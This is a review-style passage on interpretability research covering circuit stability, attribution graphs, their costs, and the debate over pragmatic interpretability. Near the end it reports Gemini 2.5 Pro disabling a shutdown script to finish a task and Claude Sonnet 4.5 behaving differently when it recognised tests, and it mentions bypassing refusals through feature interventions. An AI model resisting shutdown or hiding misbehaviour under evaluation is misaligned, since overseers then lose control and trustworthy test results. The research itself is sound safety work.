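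The index averaged 0.561 across bootstrap samples, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. It was higher when the researchers generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). Bootstrap samples should vary about as much as new samples of the same size, so the averages may partly reflect differences in how the datasets were built.

Much of the instability begins with single edges. In GPT-2 small, an edge's effect measured by exact patching typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. When the effect was estimated from gradients, the variation often exceeded the average.

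Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. For the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the chat-tuned Llama. The circuits' answers differed from the model's on 19% and 20% of prompts, yet the circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). On the "Mary and John" task, the index fell as low as 0.071, or one shared edge. This result is less informative because both circuits' answers differed from the model's on 69% of prompts, so neither circuit explained much.

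Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that different causes of instability need different responses. Their discovery method substantially reduces the variation between samples, which suggests that much of it is estimation noise. They attribute the variation between phrasings to the model, which tends to use different circuits for different templates. If so, averaging over more phrasings would combine several real circuits into one.

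### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More data can reduce noise, but sometimes several explanations would pass the same tests even with unlimited data. An explanation is identifiable if, given enough data, it would be the only one to pass the chosen tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines this in networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough that every candidate explanation can be listed. Several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the network's internal states, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network.

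Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same problem in language models, building on a demonstration by Goodfire. Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", an intermediate step in the reasoning. Yavuz wrote 20 questions with a similar hidden step and kept those that each of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters could answer. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. The model then preferred the intermediate step in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

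Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that could change the preference had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. A researcher who found only one of them could present it as the mechanism without knowing about the other.

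Such alternatives were more common when the right answer had a small lead. The search found them in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. The search also covered only the 12 selected neurons, so it may have missed alternatives that involve other neurons.

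### One recipe, three models

A circuit might be real in one model and absent from another that does the same task. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested four tasks on three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. The tasks were completing "Mary and John" sentences, choosing a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city.

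For each group, Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. For most groups, Xu repeated this with ten random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. The table gives the change in accuracy on "Mary and John" sentences in percentage points, with the average for the random sets in brackets where Xu reports one.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
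|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the recipient's name | +7 (+3) | −17 (−10) | −18 (−1) |
| Attend to the giver's name | −33 (−4) | −32 (−7) | +1 (−11) |

The most important group of heads differs in each model. Heads that attend to the recipient's name are central to the GPT-2 small circuit, but removing such heads in Pythia slightly improved accuracy. Someone who assumed the GPT-2 circuit carried over to Pythia would have picked the wrong heads.

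Xu slightly overstates the broader conclusion that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model have the same main group with a similar effect. On the city task, the previous-token heads had the largest effect in both OLMo (−32 points) and OLMoE (−38). Xu studied only one trained copy of each model, so the differences could come from the architecture, the training data or the random starting weights. The differences aren't evidence against any single circuit, because two models can work differently.

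The study also illustrates why attention patterns are weak evidence. On the city task, the heads that seemed most relevant attended to the right city, but removing them raised Pythia's accuracy from 49% to 86%.

### Safeguards and their blind spots

Comparing the chosen units with random sets of the same size, as Birardi and Paulo do, shows whether the chosen units matter more than others, but the random sets must also come from the same layers. In OLMo, removing five heads chosen for the sequence task lowered accuracy by 81 points, but all five were in the first layer, where removing five random heads lowered it by 58 points on average.

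Xu reports that removing the recipient-name heads in OLMoE did 34 times as much damage as removing random heads, compared with about 5 times for the giver-name heads in OLMo. The first ratio is high mainly because the average random effect was close to zero. Measured in standard deviations of the random results, the two effects are similar, at 3.4 and 2.7. The number of random sets also matters. With only ten, the smallest possible p in the formula above is 1/11, or about 0.09, so even a circuit that beats all ten can't pass at the 5% level.

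Units can pass this control and still have little to do with the question. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B for their effect on ten questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing neurons selected on the original questions also reduced the lead by 24% on ten new questions, so they passed a held-out test, which normally guards against circuits that fit only the prompts used to find them.

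But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals, almost nothing changed. Their activations were nearly the same on every question. Only this swap showed that the signal the answer depended on was roughly constant, and Yavuz found no sign that it carried information about any particular capital.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns several requirements into formal tests. It includes three strict ones:

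- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the original model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Two circuits that researchers had deliberately built into small transformers passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, one for completing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The "Mary and John" and later-year circuits passed none. About 20% of the edges in the "Mary and John" circuit and half of those in the later-year circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. Yet both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing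 90% as many edges as the whole model, so they are far from arbitrary.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence for a circuit than it sounds. Both tests take as their null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal, and the circuit passes unless the data reject that hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. The researchers did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

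Agreement across languages or environments (sets of prompts that share a task but differ in other ways) is a less tested safeguard. If the same units matter for the Dallas question in English and French, they probably don't just respond to English wording. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because a model may really use different circuits in each. Franco and colleagues traced the "Mary and John" circuits in four languages and found that they differed partly by language.

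| Safeguard | What it rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for multiple tests | luck in a large search | systematic errors |
| Untrained networks | results that come from the input or architecture alone | one of several equally good explanations |
| Random sets matched for size and layer | damage that any units there would cause | units that every question needs |
| Held-out prompts | a fit to the original prompts | the same general-purpose units |
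| Activations from similar prompts | units with a constant signal | one of several redundant routes |
| Resampling | dependence on a particular sample | a bias that affects every sample |
| Other languages or environments | dependence on one kind of wording | units needed for any wording |

### Whether non-uniqueness defeats mechanistic explanation

Critics who accept all these safeguards can still object that several incompatible explanations may pass every test. The evidence would then favour none of them, so calling one the mechanism that produces the network's output would be arbitrary. Larger networks have more candidate explanations, so the problem should get worse with scale.

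Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always single out one circuit. In the earlier OR gate, where either A or B is enough to produce the output, the circuits {A} and {B} are equally small and faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that no preference can settle which circuit to choose if it treats A and B alike.

Several descriptions can be true at once, perhaps at different levels of detail, as long as they don't contradict each other. "A is sufficient" and "B is sufficient" are both true of the OR gate, and a description of the whole gate explains why. The word-frequency study in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is consistent with this, because it found that circuits with different edges were interchangeable. The explanations in the capitals experiment do contradict each other, because the 12 neurons can't both carry the identity of the capital and have the same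 activations on every question.

The other reply is that explanations which agree on ordinary prompts may predict different results for an intervention. Suppose A and B, the inputs to the OR gate, are both off, and a researcher switches A on. The model's output changes from 0 to 1. The circuit {B} leaves A out, so it wrongly predicts 0, and {A} fails in the same way if the researcher switches B on instead. Only {A, B} predicts both results. If at least one candidate explanation is exactly right, adding interventions can only reduce the number that fit all the results.

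The evidence favours this second reply, at least for claims about particular units. In the capitals experiment, one extra intervention distinguished between two explanations that the usual controls had not ruled out. The first reply explains how different circuits can coexist but provides no way to tell which explanations are false.

Interventions have not yet solved the problem for whole circuits in large models. The researcher knows which units to switch on in the OR gate, but a backup route in a language model may become active only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that expose it is an open problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting every explanation consistent with the evidence. For the *Lion King* question, that would mean listing every small set of neurons found to change the answer, instead of presenting one of them as the circuit.

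## What tracing at scale has found, what it costs and where it stops

Researchers who trace a circuit by hand usually choose a prompt because they expect to find something in it. Cheap automatic annotation lets them use software to trace ordinary text and look for surprises instead. Patel and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B in 2026. They collected 1,000 snippets of one or two sentences from Wikipedia, filtering out those where the next word was a stop word like "the" or very easy to predict. Their pipeline annotated a graph for each snippet, and GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was on several criteria. The researchers used these ratings to select 10 graphs to read themselves, and found two of them interesting.

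### Two graphs out of a thousand

One of the two prompts was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Many of the active features related to rivers and streams, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the river features reflect planning, as in the "rabbit" couplet.

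The evidence for planning is much weaker here than for the couplet. "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the river features may simply make "Fork" likely, without the model having settled on any later word. Researchers could test for planning with a swap like the one in the couplet, replacing the river features at "North" and checking whether the rest of the sentence changes to match.

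The other prompt was "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which the model continued with "Animated". The most likely next words were all from names of award categories, and the graph had a separate group of features for each category, such as animation and documentary. Patel and colleagues conclude that the model promotes several continuations in parallel. This is less surprising than planning, since something must raise the logit of every word that gets a high probability. But it shows that the automatic groups can separate competing answers.

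Nobody knows how many interesting graphs the search missed, because the researchers read only those that the ratings selected. A random sample of the 990 rejected graphs would give an estimate, but a small sample would give an imprecise one. If 50 sampled graphs contained nothing of interest, the true rate could still be almost 6%, or nearly 60 missed graphs. Heavy pruning may also have hidden some mechanisms, since the search kept only enough nodes to hold 40% of the influence on the output, half the usual share.

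A search like this produces hypotheses that someone then has to test. This testing has already begun for planning in rhymes. Patel and colleagues note that Lindsey's team found the first evidence with attribution graphs and steering, and that dedicated follow-up work pursues a full account. They cite a 2025 study by Nainani and colleagues on detecting and characterising planning, and a 2026 study by Maar and colleagues that develops metrics for implicit planning in rhymes and question answering. Such metrics are needed because a graph of one couplet can't show how often a model plans.

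### Agents that answer questions about a graph

Answering a specific question doesn't require labelling every group in a graph. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) uses several AI agents to investigate a question asked in plain language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features, by following edges from node to node. The agents need no extra training. They receive written instructions and tools for each kind of task, including a tool for steering transcoder features.

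Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks related to safety:

- finding spurious features in the circuit behind a probe, where a classifier may have learned to rely on something irrelevant that happened to go with the right label in its training data;
- extracting hidden knowledge from "taboo" models, which developers have trained to keep a word secret;
- getting past a model's refusals by intervening on its features.

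On every task, the system roughly matched or beat methods that were designed for that task and didn't use the graph. This is encouraging for a general-purpose system, which also automates path-following, the step that grouping methods leave out. But where the scores are close, the simpler method has the advantage of not needing transcoders. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the success comes from the graph and how much from capable agents with a steering tool. Testing the same agents with the same tools but without the graph would separate the two.

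Good answers may also come from guessing. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues ask whether a language model could simply guess the causal graph of a task. It probably could for the Dallas prompt. Tests with hidden words are harder to pass by guessing because the question doesn't reveal the answer.

### Why answers from retrieved documents go wrong

Many AI systems look up relevant passages and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model may still answer incorrectly when the passages contain the necessary facts. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used circuit tracing to compare correct and incorrect answers. The researchers had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 write out its reasoning and answers to questions that require combining facts from several passages. The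 questions came from three collections. A second model judged the answers, and the researchers traced 500 correct and 500 incorrect ones from each collection.

They computed attributions between transcoder features and added them up by token, so their final graphs show which tokens influence which others but no longer show individual concepts. They summarised each graph with six measures:

- the length of the longest path;
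- the average number of edges per node;
- the density, which is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges;
- the share of three-node sets with no edges between them;
- the share of three-node sets in which two nodes both point to the third;
- the highest PageRank of any node, which measures how far the flow of information concentrates on one hub.

Graphs for correct answers had longer paths, more connections and less concentration on a single hub. They also had more activity in the middle layers, roughly layers 8 to 18, whereas incorrect answers relied more on early layers. The differences were similar in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

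Two of the measures, the average number of edges per node and the density, contain the same information for graphs of the same size. With V nodes and E edges, the average is 2E/V and the density is E/(V(V − 1)), so the average is always 2(V − 1) times the density. Guo and colleagues interpret the fifth measure as a sign that nodes pass information on to several others, but they define it as a count of nodes where information from two sources merges.

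A larger concern is that the correct and incorrect answers came from different questions. Harder questions may produce different graphs whether or not the model answers them correctly, so a graph's structure may reflect difficulty more than faulty reasoning. Comparing several answers to the same question would help separate these effects.

The researchers also gave the model a mixture of useful and distracting passages. When it answered wrongly, it used text that superficially resembled the question, and the retrieved passages increasingly dominated the answer. When it answered correctly, the question kept influencing how it used the passages. Guo and colleagues detected errors from the structure of the graphs and corrected some wrong answers by strengthening the question's influence as the model wrote. These corrections are better evidence than the six measures because they test the proposed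 cause.

According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic also experimented with attribution graphs as practical tools in its alignment assessment of this frontier model. The other interpretability methods it tried were sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

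### What it costs

Annotating graphs is now cheap. Patel and colleagues report that annotating a graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents and uses 34,000 input tokens and 13,000 output tokens. A graph with about 585 features costs around 60 cents and uses 728,000 input tokens and 214,000 output tokens. At these rates, annotating 1,000 of the smaller graphs costs about $50, and 1,000 of the larger ones about $600. Rating the graphs and testing the results cost extra.

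Training the transcoders takes far more resources. One problem is storing the activations they learn from. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and a residual stream with 2,048 entries. A CLT needs the input and output of every MLP layer, or 2 × 16 × 2,048 = 65,536 numbers per token. At two bytes each, a billion tokens take up 131 terabytes, in line with the more than 130 terabytes Lindsey and colleagues report.

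Researchers can avoid this storage by computing activations during training. They usually store activations to shuffle tokens from different texts, but Lindsey and colleagues found that training without shuffling hardly affected the final transcoder, although it made training less stable. Recomputing activations takes more time if the training run uses each one repeatedly.

The other problem is memory, because a CLT has so many decoders. The Llama transcoder that Draye and colleagues trained has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Each feature in the first layer has 16 decoders, each in the second has 15, and so on down to 1 in the last layer, which makes about 8.9 million decoders with 2,048 entries each. The decoders therefore have 18 billion weights and the encoders another 2 billion, while the model itself has just over 1 billion parameters. The optimiser, the algorithm that updates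 the weights in training, normally keeps two more numbers for every weight. Doubling the number of layers while keeping the same number of features per layer roughly quadruples the number of decoder weights.

CLT-Forge, the open library of Draye and colleagues, makes such a run possible on one machine with eight H100 GPUs:

- It compresses stored activations by rounding each number to one byte and then applying ordinary file compression. This reduces storage by a factor of up to 3.6 but introduces an error of 12.5% into the stored values.
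- It splits the features across GPUs, so no GPU has to hold the whole transcoder.
- It reads only the decoders of active features once few enough are active. In the Llama run, fewer than 100 were active per token after a third of the training.

The library makes CLTs accessible to academic groups, but the number of weights in a CLT still grows with the square of the number of layers. Draye and colleagues list the cost of training and analysing CLTs as a remaining limitation.

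The computation needed to produce the graphs also limits how thoroughly researchers can evaluate a new transcoder. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which introduced an improved cross-layer transcoder in November, calls 100 prompts "a substantial evaluation" because each graph requires running the replacement model and computing attributions for every active feature at every token.

### The largest models traced

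The resources that transcoders require help explain why the largest traced model varies so much in size between approaches. For the open CLTs and per-layer transcoders, the table lists the largest model for which the public tracing library had transcoders in April 2026.

| Approach | Largest model |
|---|---|
| CLT graphs inside a company | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size not public, 30 million features |
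| CLT graphs with open tools | gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters |
| Per-layer transcoder graphs with open tools | Gemma 3, 27 billion |
| Neuron graphs, grouped automatically | Qwen3, 32 billion |
| Graphs with attention units as nodes | Qwen3, 1.7 billion |
| Token-state graphs | several models, up to 14 billion |
| Feature graphs, annotated by a language model | Gemma 2, 2 billion |

Claude Opus 4.6 would probably be the largest model traced with attribution graphs, but Anthropic doesn't specify which kind of graph it used in the system card's summary. Goodfire claims that neurons are mostly readable in a model with 35 billion parameters, though it didn't trace whole prompts. Researchers have mostly tried the searches and automatic labels that make tracing scalable on models much smaller than the largest that can be traced. A thousand graphs of Gemma-2-2B provide little evidence about what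 a similar search would find in a frontier model.

### Refusals with no visible cause

Some obstacles remain even with larger transcoders. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, Ameisen and colleagues' graph had features related to refusal at the start of the model's reply. But the graph had almost nothing except error nodes on the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

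The model might have refused because it decoded the request and detected harmful content, or because of the strange spelling. The difference matters because a model that reacts only to spelling would refuse harmless scrambled requests and offer no protection against harmful requests disguised in other ways. Scrambling a harmless request in the same way and checking whether the model refuses it too would take less work than tracing the graph and be more informative here.

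Ameisen and colleagues attribute the missing features to text unlike the transcoder's training data and to dictionaries too small to contain every concept the model represents. Better designs help only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* raised the average replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 with the same number of active features, but 38% of the influence on the answer still starts in error nodes. In many cases, Lindsey and colleagues found too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

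### Features that matter because they are inactive

Attribution graphs normally leave out inactive features, such as the "can't answer" features that Claude 3.5 Haiku suppresses when it recognises a person. When the model makes something up about an unfamiliar person, it may do so because these features were wrongly suppressed, but the graph can't show what suppressed them.

Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an invented name, and keeping every feature that was active on at least one prompt of a pair. For example, a "can't answer" feature might receive +5 from the form of the question and −6 from features for a familiar person. On the Jordan prompt, its total input is −1, so it is inactive. On the Batkin prompt, the −6 is missing, so its activation is 5. Adding this feature to the Jordan graph shows the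 −6 edge from the familiar-person features.

This works only if the researcher knows which contrast to make. Otherwise, there are too many inactive features to inspect. On a 20-token prompt, a CLT with 30 million features has 600 million possible nodes, of which fewer than 5,000 are active. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning that they would turn on if a single active feature were removed.

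That search would find the "can't answer" feature in the example, but it would miss features with more than one suppressor. If two features each contributed −6, the total input would be −7, and removing either one would only raise it to −1, so the feature would stay off. Tests that remove one unit at a time have the same problem with backup routes.

### Long prompts and long answers

Graphs grow quickly with the length of the text. With 235 active features per token, a prompt of 10,000 tokens has 2.35 million feature nodes. A full graph would need a backward pass for each node and could have almost 3 trillion edges. Software can compute edges for only the most influential nodes, but nobody knows how well a small selection represents a long document. Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question whether the computation in graphs of long texts depends on a few token positions or is spread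 over many.

Reasoning models add another difficulty because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer. An attribution graph explains one token and treats all earlier tokens as input, including ones the model wrote itself. If the model writes "Dallas is in Texas" and then answers "Austin", a graph for "Austin" may lead back to the written word "Texas" and stop there. Finding out why the model wrote "Texas" requires another graph. Explaining every token of a 5,000-token answer would take 5,000 graphs. Annotating them would cost about $250 even at 5 cents per graph, and someone would still have to join the graphs together.

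Some researchers trace only part of the text. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens of the model's reasoning and combines the results into a compact graph for each sentence. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, merges single-token graphs into one graph for each of 20 responses of up to 300 tokens, then matches concepts across responses to find those that recur.

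The graphs in *Risk and Refusal* come from small models because the study's main models lacked open weights or compatible transcoders. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the small models, also lacked transcoders, so the researchers traced its responses with Qwen3-1.7B. Those graphs show how Qwen3-1.7B processes the text, which may differ from how Qwen2.5-1.5B produced it. The researchers describe the study's graphs as showing which concepts recur, and they make no claims about causes.

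### Tracing influence through the written text

CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) handles long answers by leaving out the model's internal units altogether. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use the same name for their graphs as Anthropic does, but their nodes are the tokens of the prompt and of the model's own output. To reduce the amount of computation, they group the tokens into sentences in practice. The graph is built as follows:

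1. For each generated token, an existing attribution method scores the influence of every earlier token.
2. The software sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so the influences on each generated token add up to 1.
3. It adds up the strength of all paths from each prompt token to the part of the output under study.

The sum over paths is the same one that gives a node's influence in a feature graph.

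Earlier methods counted only the prompt's direct influence on the answer. Suppose a prompt has two sentences, P and Q, and the model writes an intermediate step before its answer. The step gets 0.9 of its influence from P and 0.1 from Q. The answer gets 0.7 from the step, 0.1 from P and 0.2 from Q. Direct influence alone makes Q seem twice as important as P. Including the path through the step raises P's influence to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and Q's to 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

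Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five attribution methods and tested it on multi-step questions with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. CAGE made the attributions more faithful, with average gains of up to 40%. Some improvement on such questions is to be expected, since the base methods ignored all influence between generated tokens, but the size of the gains suggests that ignoring this influence matters in practice.

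The graph can show that "Texas" in the reasoning influenced "Austin", but not which features or heads were responsible. It also can't show that one sentence made a later one less likely, because it discards negative scores. Walker and Ewetz found this necessary because negative values make the sums over many paths unstable. Setting negative scores to zero can change the shares considerably, as it can in a feature graph.

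Normalisation also hides the strength of an influence. If two earlier tokens each have a score of 0.001, each gets a share of one half, the same as if both scores were 10. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as a structured abstraction and don't claim that it shows the model's internal computation. The graph is therefore best suited to finding the important sentences in a long answer, which a researcher could then trace in more detail with features.

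### Whether to keep pursuing circuits

These limitations are part of a wider dispute about what interpretability research should aim for. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which have a clear result and stand in for the real goal. The team also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning.

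The team's own work on sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved results on measures such as reconstruction error, but couldn't tell how much a lower error mattered. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, including a model's hidden goal.

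The post's main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction representing this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than this simple steering. Nanda (2025) uses the same example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for testing methods on concrete tasks.

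In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A circuit would have added little, because reading the reasoning took little effort and gave an explanation that correctly predicted the effect of changing the prompt.

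The team still recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has trained CLTs and can generate the graphs easily, and it doesn't say that work on circuits should stop. Its argument is mainly against investing in better transcoders without a task they would help with.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a personal reply in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of print statements. Each print statement gives only a little information, while a debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future systems will differ from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

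Gao argues that ambitious interpretability work has made measurable progress. The circuit found in 2022 for the "Mary and John" task had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP layers. Gao's team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. It also uses a stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over general text instead of averages over the task. However, the team trained new models with sparse connections to get these circuits, so the results don't show that existing models contain circuits as simple. Gao considers Anthropic's circuit tracing part of the same programme, but says it gives up some rigour to work on frontier models.

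One critic of Gao's essay argued that no person could keep every detail of a large network in mind, and that a partial answer can always miss hidden structure. Backup components and heads that work against the right answer make this a practical problem too. A supporter said that simpler methods can ultimately achieve less. If developers use a signal from inside the model to correct it, training may hide the signal, whereas a deeper understanding might let them fix the cause.

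Researchers also disagree about what proxy tasks reward. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such tests favour whatever beats a simple baseline, even if it adds nothing to understanding. The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by having researchers find a goal deliberately hidden in a model.

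Hidden-goal tests are probably the fairest for circuit tracing, since its main advantage is finding mechanisms nobody had guessed. Matching a simpler method, as Circuit Oracle did on at least some tasks, isn't enough to justify training a CLT for that task alone. Training one may still be worthwhile if the same CLT is then used for thousands of questions, because it only has to be trained once.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, also from December 2025, proposes training AI assistants to interpret other models. An assistant might learn to predict the effects of interventions, or to find neurons whose removal turns off a behaviour. To let people access what it knows, one part would have to compress the activations into a short list of concepts, and another would answer questions from that list alone. Such an assistant could improve with more data and computing power without anyone drawing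 a circuit. Its explanations would need the same checks as an automatically labelled graph, because an assistant can correctly predict a model's behaviour but give the wrong reason for it.
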